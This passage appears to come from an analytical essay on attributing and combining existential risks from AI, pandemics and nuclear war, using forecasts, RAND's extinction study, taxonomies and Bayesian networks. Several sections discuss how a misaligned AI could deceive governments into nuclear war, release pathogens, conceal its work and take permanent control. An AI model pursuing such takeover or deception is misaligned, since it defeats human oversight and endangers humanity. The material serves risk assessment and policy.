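A table with one row for AI has no obvious place for this collapse. If the row covers loss of control, as Ord's mainly does, the collapse falls outside it. An analyst might put it under nuclear war if nuclear weapons did the final damage, or under "other anthropogenic risks". If every row counts only hazards that would be existential by themselves, the collapse is missing from the table, like Brennan's nuclear war followed by a pandemic.

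The "but for" test from the forecasting tournament is also awkward here, because AI as a whole could be responsible for the collapse even though no particular AI system was. Without AI, the collapse would not have happened. But if the propaganda system had never existed, a similar one might have done the same damage, and the same could be true of every other system in the scenario.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risk into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Systemic risk comes from the way AI changes society as a whole, and Kasirzadeh's scenario fits in this category. The paper treats competition between developers, accidents and failures of coordination as amplifiers that make all three kinds of risk more likely. Like great-power war in Ord's table, an amplifier should not have its own row. Grey and Segerie also warn that most real cases will mix the categories,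 so a model with three rows for AI still needs an attribution rule.

The accumulative hypothesis also changes how much dependence matters. Suppose that five harms each have a 20% chance of becoming severe, and that civilisation collapses only if all five do:

| Relation between the harms | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.03% |
| Each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones are severe | 2.6% |
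| They always become severe together | 20% |

Each harm could have a 20% chance in all three cases, yet the largest result is over 600 times the smallest. Dependence matters far less in a list of separate risks like Ord's, where even the extreme case of a shared response changed the total by about one percentage point.

In this example, preventing any one of the five harms would prevent the collapse, so their contributions to the risk, like those of Ord's risk factors, do not add up to the total. A government could reduce the risk without acting on the most advanced AI, perhaps by making power grids more secure. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control of advanced AI to address decisive risk, and regulators in each sector to watch for accumulating harms and share what they find, much as financial regulators do.

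Pausing the development of superintelligence would do little to reduce the accumulative risk if systems already in use kept causing harm. In the timing models, this harm would appear as a rise in the yearly rate of other risks.

### Would civilisation recover?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed many times without driving humanity extinct or permanently ruining its prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected than any earlier civilisation, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that quickly disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

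This explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent. Covid-19 reached almost every country, but economies and supply chains recovered. A better reply is that earlier collapses were regional, so people elsewhere kept the knowledge and trade that helped survivors rebuild, whereas a worldwide collapse would leave nobody outside it. Still, survivors would have books, tools and buildings, and Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely.

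The objection is therefore strong against the scenario as an existential catastrophe but much weaker against it as a global one. Kasirzadeh allows for this by offering a more modest version of her hypothesis, about catastrophic rather than existential risk. The surveillance in her scenario may support the existential version better than the wars do. If a repressive government used AI to make its rule permanent, humanity would lose its potential even if the power grids kept working.

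She also answers the objection that so many interacting harms are impossible to track. She sees this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring and to simulate how the harms interact. That is sensible research advice, but the simulations would still need estimates of how strongly each harm affects the others. She acknowledges that nobody has a good method for calculating the combined risk, and defends the hypothesis partly by saying there is no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive one. This argument gives no reason to assign it a high probability, particularly since the full scenario needs many things to go wrong together.

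### Experts' forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Researchers have tried hardest to measure these links in biology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described studies of the subject as early-stage and often speculative. A survey of experts and a laboratory trial have since provided more substantial evidence.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for thirteen scenarios about what AI could do, and for scenarios in which governments and companies had adopted safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*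 gives these median estimates from the experts:

| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were controls meant to stop users from getting around AI models' restrictions, and a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. The experts estimated that these would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds in the influenza scenario. How much AI raises the risk of an epidemic therefore depends heavily on policy, and an estimate that ignores safeguards could be about three times too high.

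The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A world in which half of non-experts can make a virus seems more dangerous than one in which AI does well on a test, but its median estimate is lower (1.25% versus 1.5%). The experts may have taken the test result as a sign of rapid progress in AI generally. Or they may not have closely compared their answers to different scenarios, in which case the difference means little.

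Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. An expert who gave the median answers should therefore have raised their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that experts did not make this change. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the test. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. They may have differed from the earlier survey's respondents in other ways, and some may not have known about o3. But the result is a reason to doubt that the test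 score increases the risk fivefold.

These epidemics are also much smaller than the catastrophes in the earlier models. A death toll of 100,000 is about eight thousand times below the threshold of 10% of humanity. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that, under certain assumptions about how AI helps science undergraduates, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic, which is still hundreds of times below the threshold.

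It would be a mistake to apply the fivefold increase to Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics (giving 16.7%, more than his 10% for AI), even if the fivefold figure were right. AI that helps many people cause small epidemics may do much less to help anyone cause an existential one, and Ord's 3.3% presumably includes some of AI's effect already.

### The novice trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a laboratory how much AI would help, which the survey had asked people to guess. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants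 worked alone on five tasks that together represented the skills needed to make a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The 77 forecasters in the later survey had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it. The virologists among them were the least accurate, predicting 40% and 30%.

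The AI group did slightly better in other respects. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Combining the results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

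This result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

The trial differed from a real attempt to make a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced systems could do.

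Even so, the trial casts doubt on using test scores to predict epidemics. The participants had access to o3, the model that had matched the virologists on the test. Novices may not know which questions to ask, and they may not notice when an answer is wrong. People in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The people who used AI most were no more successful at the one task where the researchers could check this.

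### From laboratory skill to epidemic risk

When the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine that a repeat of the trial with newer models had found a larger effect. If a quarter of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the others did, the median estimate was 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if 5% did.

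A simple formula roughly fits these answers. Let *r* be the number of times more likely novices are to succeed with AI than without it:

annual risk = 0.2% + 0.1% × r

With no help from AI, *r* is 1 and the risk is 0.3%. If AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed, the risk rises to 0.7%. If it makes them ten times as likely, the risk rises to 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. The forecasters answered as if about a third of the original 0.3% came from novices and the rest from skilled people and accidents, which the novices' success would not affect.

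Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on the three core tasks together 1.32 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. By the formula, mid-2025 AI would raise the annual risk from 0.3% to about 0.33%, or to 0.44% at the top of the range. Both are well below the 1.5% experts gave for AI with o3's test score. The forecasters expected 11% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2030, about twice the 2025 rate. That would give a risk of roughly 0.4% if the success rate without AI stayed the same.

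The formula describes what the forecasters believed, and there have been too few human-caused epidemics to test it. It also assumes that AI helps only novices. Skilled people can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and Hong and colleagues contrast their result with demonstrations in which AI helped trained researchers work faster. If AI doubled the 0.2% annual risk that does not come from novices, the total would rise to 0.5%, even if novices gained nothing.

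## Nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering as means for a misaligned AI

In the biology studies, people choose to cause an epidemic and AI may help them. A misaligned AI system might also start one itself, or use nuclear weapons or geoengineering to harm people. These other hazards would then be ways an AI catastrophe could happen, so limiting the harm they can cause would also partly limit AI risk.

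### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three set out to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. To do so, they worked out how AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

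Only the death of every human being counted. The team asked whether an AI could achieve this and left aside whether it would try. They doubted that estimates of the probability of extinction were much use to policymakers, and their results take the form of verdicts and conditions. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's verdict on each hazard:

| Hazard | Could AI use it to cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
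|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | People are too dispersed for existing arsenals to kill everyone |
| Pathogens | The team could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive the pandemic |
| Geoengineering | The hazard is a true extinction threat, but AI's role in it is unclear | An AI would have to hide industrial production on a huge scale |

Vermeer expects some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the population. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. Deliberate heating with much more potent greenhouse gases might leave nowhere habitable, so the report calls geoengineering a potential refutation of its hypothesis.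 The refutation is only potential because people might be able to do the same without AI.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. An objective to cause it.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing.
4. The ability to keep operating without human maintainers, because it would have to pursue the survivors after society collapsed.

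According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any one of these four capabilities would fail, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He still thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The conditions form a chain like Carlsmith's, but the same chain applies to all three hazards, so the risks of an AI using them are not independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI will meet all four conditions, and that pathogens and geoengineering would then each give it a 40% chance of success, independently of each other. Each route carries a 2% risk. The total risk is 3.2%, rather than the 4.0% that results from treating the two routes as independent risks, because both depend on the same AI. Adding other weapons cannot raise the total above 5%.

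The separate verdicts also leave out combinations. The report recognises that a capable attacker might use several methods together, so that no single method would have to reach everyone. It adds that a collapse could leave survivors much more vulnerable to later natural disasters. Nuclear weapons might therefore contribute to extinction even though they could not cause it alone, as in Brennan's example of a nuclear war followed by a pandemic. An analyst who entered zero for nuclear extinction because of the nuclear verdict would need to count these combinations elsewhere.

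The conclusion about nuclear weapons also depends on the size of present arsenals. At a RAND question-and-answer session reported by The Debrief, a researcher named Geist agreed that existing weapons probably could not cause extinction, but said that a country could apparently build an arsenal that might.

### Catastrophes that are permanent and losses without a catastrophe

RAND's study covers one outcome and three means. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include more outcomes and do not restrict the means. They define two events:

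- **C** is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. The analyst has to specify it exactly.
- **E** is an existential outcome. It happens if humanity goes extinct, permanently loses the capacity to sustain a viable civilisation, or permanently loses meaningful influence over its future.

A war can be part of C without leading to E, if civilisation recovers. E can also happen without C, if people gradually hand their decisions to AI systems and can never take them back. The total is therefore:

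P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

This holds whether or not the two events are independent. Every future in which E happens either contains the catastrophe or does not, and no future can do both, so the two groups cover everything once. The probability of an existential outcome with a catastrophe can also be written as:

P(E and C) = P(C) × (1 − Q)

Here Q is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome if the catastrophe happens. For example, if an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and Q is 80%, the chance of both a catastrophe and an existential outcome is 2%. If there is also a 3% chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe, the total is 5%, and a model that covered only catastrophes would miss more than half of it. The paper itself gives no estimates.

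Assuming independence is a problem again when estimating Q from its parts. Suppose that after a catastrophe humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, a 90% chance of avoiding permanent collapse and a 90% chance of keeping its influence. Multiplying these gives 73%, but that assumes the three are independent. Q could be anywhere from 70%, if no two of the losses ever occur together, to 90%, if all three always do. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the existential risk from catastrophes ranges from 1% to 3%.

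Q is also a poor measure of progress by itself. Of the 10% in the example, 8 percentage points are recoverable catastrophes and 2 are permanent. If a safeguard prevents 5 points of the recoverable ones and half a point of the permanent ones, existential risk from catastrophes falls from 2% to 1.5%. But Q also falls, from 80% to 67%, because the safeguard prevents a larger share of the recoverable catastrophes than of the permanent ones. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the joint probabilities.

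An analyst who uses this partition has to make several judgements, including how large an event must be to count as a catastrophe. If an AI provokes a war that kills 5% of humanity and then takes permanent control, this future falls under "not C" with a threshold of 10% and under "C" with a threshold of 1%. The total is the same either way, as long as the analyst estimates both terms.

The definition also leaves open how much AI must contribute to an outcome. The paper covers misaligned systems, harmful use by people, careless organisations and competition between developers. A nuclear war that began after an AI system gave a general bad advice might qualify, though the general might have attacked anyway. It is unclear whether E includes existential outcomes unconnected to AI. The definition lists only the three outcomes, so read literally, "E and not C" would include an asteroid impact.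 The paper's focus on AI suggests that E excludes such cases.

The formula also cannot show that the catastrophe caused the permanent loss. Civilisation might recover completely from an AI-provoked war, then lose control of a different AI system a century later. Both C and E would have happened, but preventing the war might have made no difference to E. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the formula is only accounting and that each causal claim needs its own evidence. They also point out that a failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

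Like RAND, they count access to outside systems, the ability to keep operating and skill in strategy among the things that make an AI dangerous, but they do not treat these as necessary for every disaster. A single action can have effects that continue after the AI is stopped. For example, a pathogen would keep spreading after people shut down the system that released it. RAND's condition about operating without maintainers is therefore more convincing for extinction, where an AI has to reach the last survivors, than for a catastrophe that kills half of humanity.

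### Classifying catastrophes by who intends them

A catastrophe that involves both AI and a pathogen could also be classified by who meant to cause harm. Newspapers often use a simple version of this approach. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for example, divides experts' worries into people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use five categories for what they call omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans:

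| Who intends to kill | Example scenario |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines come to dominate the economy and politics, farmland gives way to solar panels, and most people starve |
| States | Automated defences answer each other's attacks until a world war kills almost everyone |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen |
| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity dead uses AI to plan and rehearse an attack |
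| AI | AI systems take control, build an economy that does not need people, and exterminate them |

The categories cover every omnicide, because either somebody intends to kill or nobody does. Some events fit several categories, so Critch and Tsimerman suggest using the first that fits. They also apply a principle from murder law and count an omnicide as intentional if somebody intended to kill some people, even if nobody wanted so many to die.

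In the robotics company scenario, the company vaccinates its own staff and hopes to bargain for their safety, but the bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. The event can be labelled an engineered pandemic, a result of war, or an AI catastrophe, since the company's robots built and ran the laboratory. The robots did what the company wanted, so this is not a case of misalignment, and the taxonomy places it under institutions.

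The order of the categories puts human causes ahead of AI. Suppose a misaligned system deceives two governments into a nuclear war that kills almost everyone. The governments intend to kill their enemies, so the event counts as omnicide by states. The AI category covers only cases that no human intention fits, so using the taxonomy to estimate the risk from misaligned AI would give too low a figure. The entrants who built the scenario tree instead counted AI-started wars as loss of control. The taxonomy's order is less of a problem for finding ways to prevent each kind of event, which is how Critch and Tsimerman hope people will use it.

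RAND concluded that extinction could not happen by accident, but it studied only nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, each of which would require a deliberate effort to reach everyone. An objective to cause extinction is therefore necessary for those means, but not for the taxonomy's scenario in which nobody intends to kill. In that scenario, people lose their food supply because the machines have no use for farms, which could take decades and needs no weapon. It does require people to lose nearly all their political and economic power beforehand, and the taxonomy offers little explanation of why they would let that happen.

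### Where these events go in a table of risks

RAND has treated the other hazards both as separate risks and as means AI could use. *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) describes an assessment that lists AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics and sudden climate change as separate hazards, alongside asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND's study of extinction a few months later examined how AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. Both approaches are reasonable, but an analyst who combines estimates from the two needs to know whether each one counts a pandemic caused by AI, for example, under AI or under pandemics.

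The next table shows how several events would count under different rules. The first four kill almost everyone.

| Event | Hazard row | Row for loss of control of AI | Category by intent | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI releases a pathogen | Pandemics | Counts | AI | E and C |
| A misaligned AI deceives governments into nuclear war | Nuclear war | Counts | States | E and C |
| A company uses obedient AI to make and release a pathogen | Pandemics | Does not count | Institutions | E and C |
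| A machine economy displaces farming and people starve | None | Counts, if gradual loss is included | Nobody | E and C |
| An AI takes permanent control and nobody dies | None | Counts | None | E and not C |

Adding separate rows for AI, nuclear war and pandemics would count a catastrophe twice if a misaligned AI caused it with nuclear weapons or a pathogen. The tournament's "but for" rule would not prevent this double counting. The size of the error depends on how much of the nuclear and pandemic risk comes from misaligned AI.

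The same three rows could also omit an event. Pandemic specialists might leave the company's pathogen to the AI specialists because robots made it. The AI specialists, asked about loss of control, would leave it out because the robots were obedient. This omission is harder to notice than double counting because no row looks wrong by itself.

Even with AI-started events removed, the nuclear and pandemic rows would still depend on how AI had changed the chance and severity of the remaining events. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* breaks risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and argues that AI may affect all three at once. For pandemics, AI could give attackers new abilities, create gaps in oversight and leave less time to respond.

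Measuring risk in expected deaths avoids part of the difficulty. Sienicki and Sienicki show that expected losses from different hazards add up even when the hazards are dependent, whereas the probability of at least one catastrophe depends on how likely the hazards are to occur together. However, each death must still be counted only once, and the estimate for each hazard must include the effects of the others. A measure based on deaths would also miss an AI takeover that kills no one.

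A better solution is to record the initiator and the means separately. An analyst could use rows for misaligned AI, people using AI and people acting without it, and columns for nuclear weapons, pathogens, other means and no weapon. Each future would go into one cell, with a stated rule for mixed cases. The row totals would give the risk from each initiator, and the column totals would give the risk involving each means. Adding the misaligned AI row to the pathogen column would count their shared cell twice.

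Because these risks overlap, one policy can reduce several of them. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, whether or not AI is the main danger. As in the scenario tree, counting AI-started pandemics only as AI risk would understate the benefit of surveillance.

Preventing AI-started pandemics might remove less than their full contribution to existential risk, because a capable AI that could not use a pathogen might use something else. If half of these catastrophes would have happened by another means, preventing all the pandemics would remove only half of their contribution. Measures that weaken one of RAND's four conditions, such as keeping AI systems away from critical infrastructure, could reduce the risk from several weapons at once.

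### Loss of control without mass killing

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND's standard is too strict, because people who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of its 9 million people, or about 0.01%. The group argues that an AI could take control in a similar way, perhaps using propaganda and hired workers, and could then cause extinction later by any means.

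Readers of the reply objected that this changed the subject, because RAND had deliberately asked about techniques that could kill everyone. One reader wanted a concrete example of a technique RAND had missed. The group answered that control makes killing easier, because a ruler can order some people to make weapons or kill others, and that an AI in permanent control would be in no hurry.

The argument about time is persuasive. The obstacles RAND identifies are greatest for an AI that has to attack while people can still resist, hide and stop maintaining its machines. In the taxonomy's AI scenario, the systems take control first, keep the survivors content, and kill them only after robots have replaced human workers. By then the systems no longer need to hide their plans or rely on human maintainers, so RAND's assessments of each weapon are of little use in judging this scenario.

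The Dutch example is less persuasive. The German army had already been fighting in the country for four days, so the bombing alone did not produce the surrender. Allied armies also freed the Netherlands five years later, so the quick surrender is weak evidence that an AI takeover would be permanent. But if an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside armies to help.

Comparing RAND's conditions with those for permanent control shows which parts of the task become easier:

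| RAND's condition for extinction | Is it necessary for permanent control? |
|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | No. Control only has to be useful for some other objective |
| Control over key physical systems | Yes, at least enough to prevent effective resistance |
| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | Probably, until people can no longer stop the AI |
| The ability to operate without human maintainers | No. Living people could do the maintenance |

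Permanent control requires the AI to keep billions of living people from regaining power for as long as humanity exists, whereas extinction is permanent by definition. Control might fail because the system breaks down, other AI systems oppose it, or the people who maintain it refuse to continue. Whether control is easier to achieve than extinction therefore depends on how hard control is to keep, which neither RAND nor the reply examines in detail.

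People could also lose control gradually, without a takeover. They might delegate decisions to AI because it makes them better or more cheaply, and eventually lose the skills and institutions they need to manage without it. Sienicki and Sienicki include this as an existential outcome but stress that delegation alone is not enough, because people who can still replace the systems or change their objectives have not lost control. An argument for this route has to explain why every realistic means of regaining control would be permanently lost.

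RAND researcher Boudreaux said at the session The Debrief reported on that people could suffer an existential loss without going extinct if they no longer did anything meaningful or felt connected to one another. That is broader than loss of control, since people might keep their political power and still live this way. Including it would raise estimates of existential risk, but analysts would first have to agree on how much meaning and connection people must lose for it to count.

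The appropriate endpoint depends on the question. RAND's findings bear directly on the tournament's forecasts of extinction, in which some teams also argued that people in remote places would survive. The findings are much less relevant to Ord's 10% or Carlsmith's chain, which concern permanent loss of control. A reader persuaded by RAND could reasonably lower an estimate of extinction from AI and leave an estimate of existential catastrophe almost unchanged, expecting more of the AI catastrophes to leave survivors and fewer to appear in any row based on deaths.

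## A joint model worked through with numbers

A joint model assigns a probability to every combination of events, such as a war and a pandemic without an AI catastrophe. Those probabilities determine the total risk, the overlap between two risks and the effect of preventing a war. But somebody has to supply them, and there can be a great many.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network keeps the number of probabilities to estimate manageable by leaving out links that the analyst considers unimportant. The analyst estimates each event's probability for every combination of its direct causes, multiplies these estimates to get the probability of each complete combination of events, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations of interest. One contest essay applied this method to AI risk alone.

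An analyst also makes an assumption by leaving out an arrow. If arrows run from war to both catastrophes but not between them, the assumption is that the catastrophes are independent of each other both in a world at war and in a world at peace. They can still be dependent overall, because a pandemic catastrophe would be evidence of war, which affects the probability of the other catastrophe.

Leaving arrows out of a network greatly reduces the number of estimates it needs. Ord's table has eleven hazards, and adding great-power war makes twelve yes-or-no events with 4,096 possible combinations. A model that allowed for every interaction would need 4,095 estimates, which is too many to be practical. A network in which war is the only link between hazards needs 23, one for war and two for each hazard. That is about twice the eleven estimates Ord made.

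*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends networks for unprecedented dangers because, unlike regression models, they do not need data on past disasters. Analysts can instead estimate the conditions that would lead to a disaster and calculate from those estimates, though any errors in them will affect the result.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also lists copulas, functions that join separate risk estimates with a chosen strength of dependence. For two yes-or-no events, choosing that strength means choosing how often both happen. A copula needs fewer estimates than a network and can give the same total. But it has no variable for war, so an analyst cannot use it to estimate the effect of preventing one.

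### The MTAIR project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to draw the whole debate about AI risk as one diagram. Davidmanheim (2021) introduced a preliminary version in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, and *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is the summary report. The team started from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements and expanded it by reviewing the literature and consulting experts.

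The model covers analogies and general beliefs about AI, the routes to highly capable AI, how quickly its abilities might grow, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, what safety research could achieve, and how people might lose control. An arrow means that information about one question should change the answer to another, whether or not one causes the other. The team planned to draw the map first and then add experts' probabilities. The 2022 report includes initial software that accepts these estimates.

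None of these parts is about war or pandemics. To study how either interacts with AI, a user would have to add it and decide which existing parts it affects.

In the online discussion *Who is working on structured crowd forecasting*, a team member explained why they had not built one large Bayesian network. Modellers must make strong claims about which events are independent given others, and if one claim fails, they have to redo large parts of the network. The team chose Analytica, the program behind the interactive version of Carlsmith's premises. Analytica allows more flexible relationships between variables, but modellers cannot easily use it to infer causes from effects, as they can with a Bayesian network.

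The team also found that asking for probabilities was premature because experts disagreed about what some of the terms meant. An average of two estimates is meaningless if the experts were estimating different things. The team therefore designed an exercise in which experts spend time sorting cards with AI safety terms into groups and explaining their choices before they give any probabilities.

Some of this work can be automated. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, extracting the structure first and then the probabilities. Meyer reports that this reduced weeks of manual work on arguments such as Carlsmith's to minutes, but calls the extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary. The larger problem is that published arguments seldom contain the numbers needed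 to study interactions. Carlsmith, for example, gives no probabilities for his premises in a world at war, so software can't extract them.

### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute used much smaller networks in their report, *Conditional Trees*. They searched for earlier events that would most change people's forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They used the tournament's "but for" test, so an extinction counts even if AI causes it with a pathogen or nuclear weapons.

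The work had four stages:

1. Interviewers spent about an hour with each of 24 people, 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change the person's forecast.
2. A team of writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise terms.
3. Eight superforecasters gave quick judgments on all 75, at about a minute each. Partly on that basis, the researchers chose a shorter list and added two popular questions from Metaculus, making 13.
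4. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, or more than four hours in total. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each. The researchers later put two more of the 75 to the superforecasters.

For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely AI extinction would be if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues then calculated how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would resolve on average. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a probability is 0% or 100% and highest when it is 50%:

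H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

If *U* is extinction caused by AI and *c* is the earlier event, the score is:

share resolved = [H(P(U)) − P(c) × H(P(U given c)) − P(not c) × H(P(U given not c))] / H(P(U))

A question scores well if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. A question about an unlikely event can also score well if enough of the risk depends on that event. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would prevent large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030, but thought this would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Half of the extinction risk in that person's forecast therefore came from this scenario, and the question scored 25%.

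The table includes the two questions that deal most directly with other hazards:

| Event | Chance (superforecasters) | Effect on AI extinction risk | Uncertainty resolved (superforecasters) | Uncertainty resolved (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6% | × 23 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI prevents many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030 | 16% | × 13 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
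| By 2030, experts judge extinction-level pathogens possible and soon feasible at low cost | 39% | × 1.9 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2030, AI has a role in controlling nuclear weapons, or nuclear experts are worried about AI | 18% | × 1.5 | 0.68% | Not asked |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 34% | × 0.8 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Superforecasters thought that dangerous pathogens would nearly double the risk of extinction from AI. The experts thought the pathogens would lower it by 20%, but only five experts answered that question. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the scores of individual questions, and one person often accounted for most of a high average. The results are better evidence that the method works than that any particular event matters. By the superforecasters' estimates, the interview questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative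 as popular questions from forecasting websites.

Scoring the questions separately does not show how the events affect one another, so the researchers asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. Each superforecaster had to estimate the probability of every combination and the probability of extinction given that combination, for a total of 32 numbers. A fifth question would have doubled this to 64.

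On average, the seven put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.94%. This rose 6.6-fold, to 6.21%, if extinction-level pathogens became feasible and AI also killed over a million people. Multiplying the separate effects in the table would have given a factor of about 44. Part of the gap arises because the answers were averaged differently in the two surveys and some people had changed their starting forecasts. Even so, multiplying effects that people estimated one at a time is unreliable.

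The forecasters found these questions hard, and many at first gave answers implying that an event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. The survey software detected such errors and prompted revisions, but it could not assess the quality of the revised answers. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has ten of the project's questions open to public forecasts. From 2030, as the first of them resolve, researchers can check whether people change their minds as much as they had predicted.

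### Three events

A small network can show how the two main kinds of dependence affect total risk. All inputs below are invented. As in the tournament, a catastrophe here means a global catastrophe, so two can happen in the same century. War counts only as a cause of the other two events, not as a catastrophe itself.

There is a 20% chance of a great-power war. The war raises the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI from 9% to 14%, because governments test their systems less. It raises the chance of a pandemic catastrophe from 2.5% to 7%, because states develop biological weapons and stop cooperating on public health. The two catastrophes are independent once war is given:

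| | War (20%) | No war (80%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned-AI catastrophe | 14% | 9% | 10% |
| Pandemic catastrophe | 7% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Both | 0.98% | 0.23% | 0.38% |
| At least one | 20.02% | 11.28% | 13.02% |

The overall figures are weighted averages. For AI, 20% × 14% + 80% × 9% = 10%. An analyst who had only the two overall risks, 10% and 3.4%, and assumed they were independent would calculate a total of 13.06%. The true total is 13.02%. War makes an AI catastrophe about one and a half times as likely and a pandemic nearly three times as likely, but ignoring this shared effect changes the total by only 0.04 percentage points.

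The reason is that the error is a product of several small numbers. If *w* is the probability of war:

error = w × (1 − w) × (increase in AI risk) × (increase in pandemic risk)

= 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.045 = 0.00036, or 0.036 percentage points

### Preventing the war

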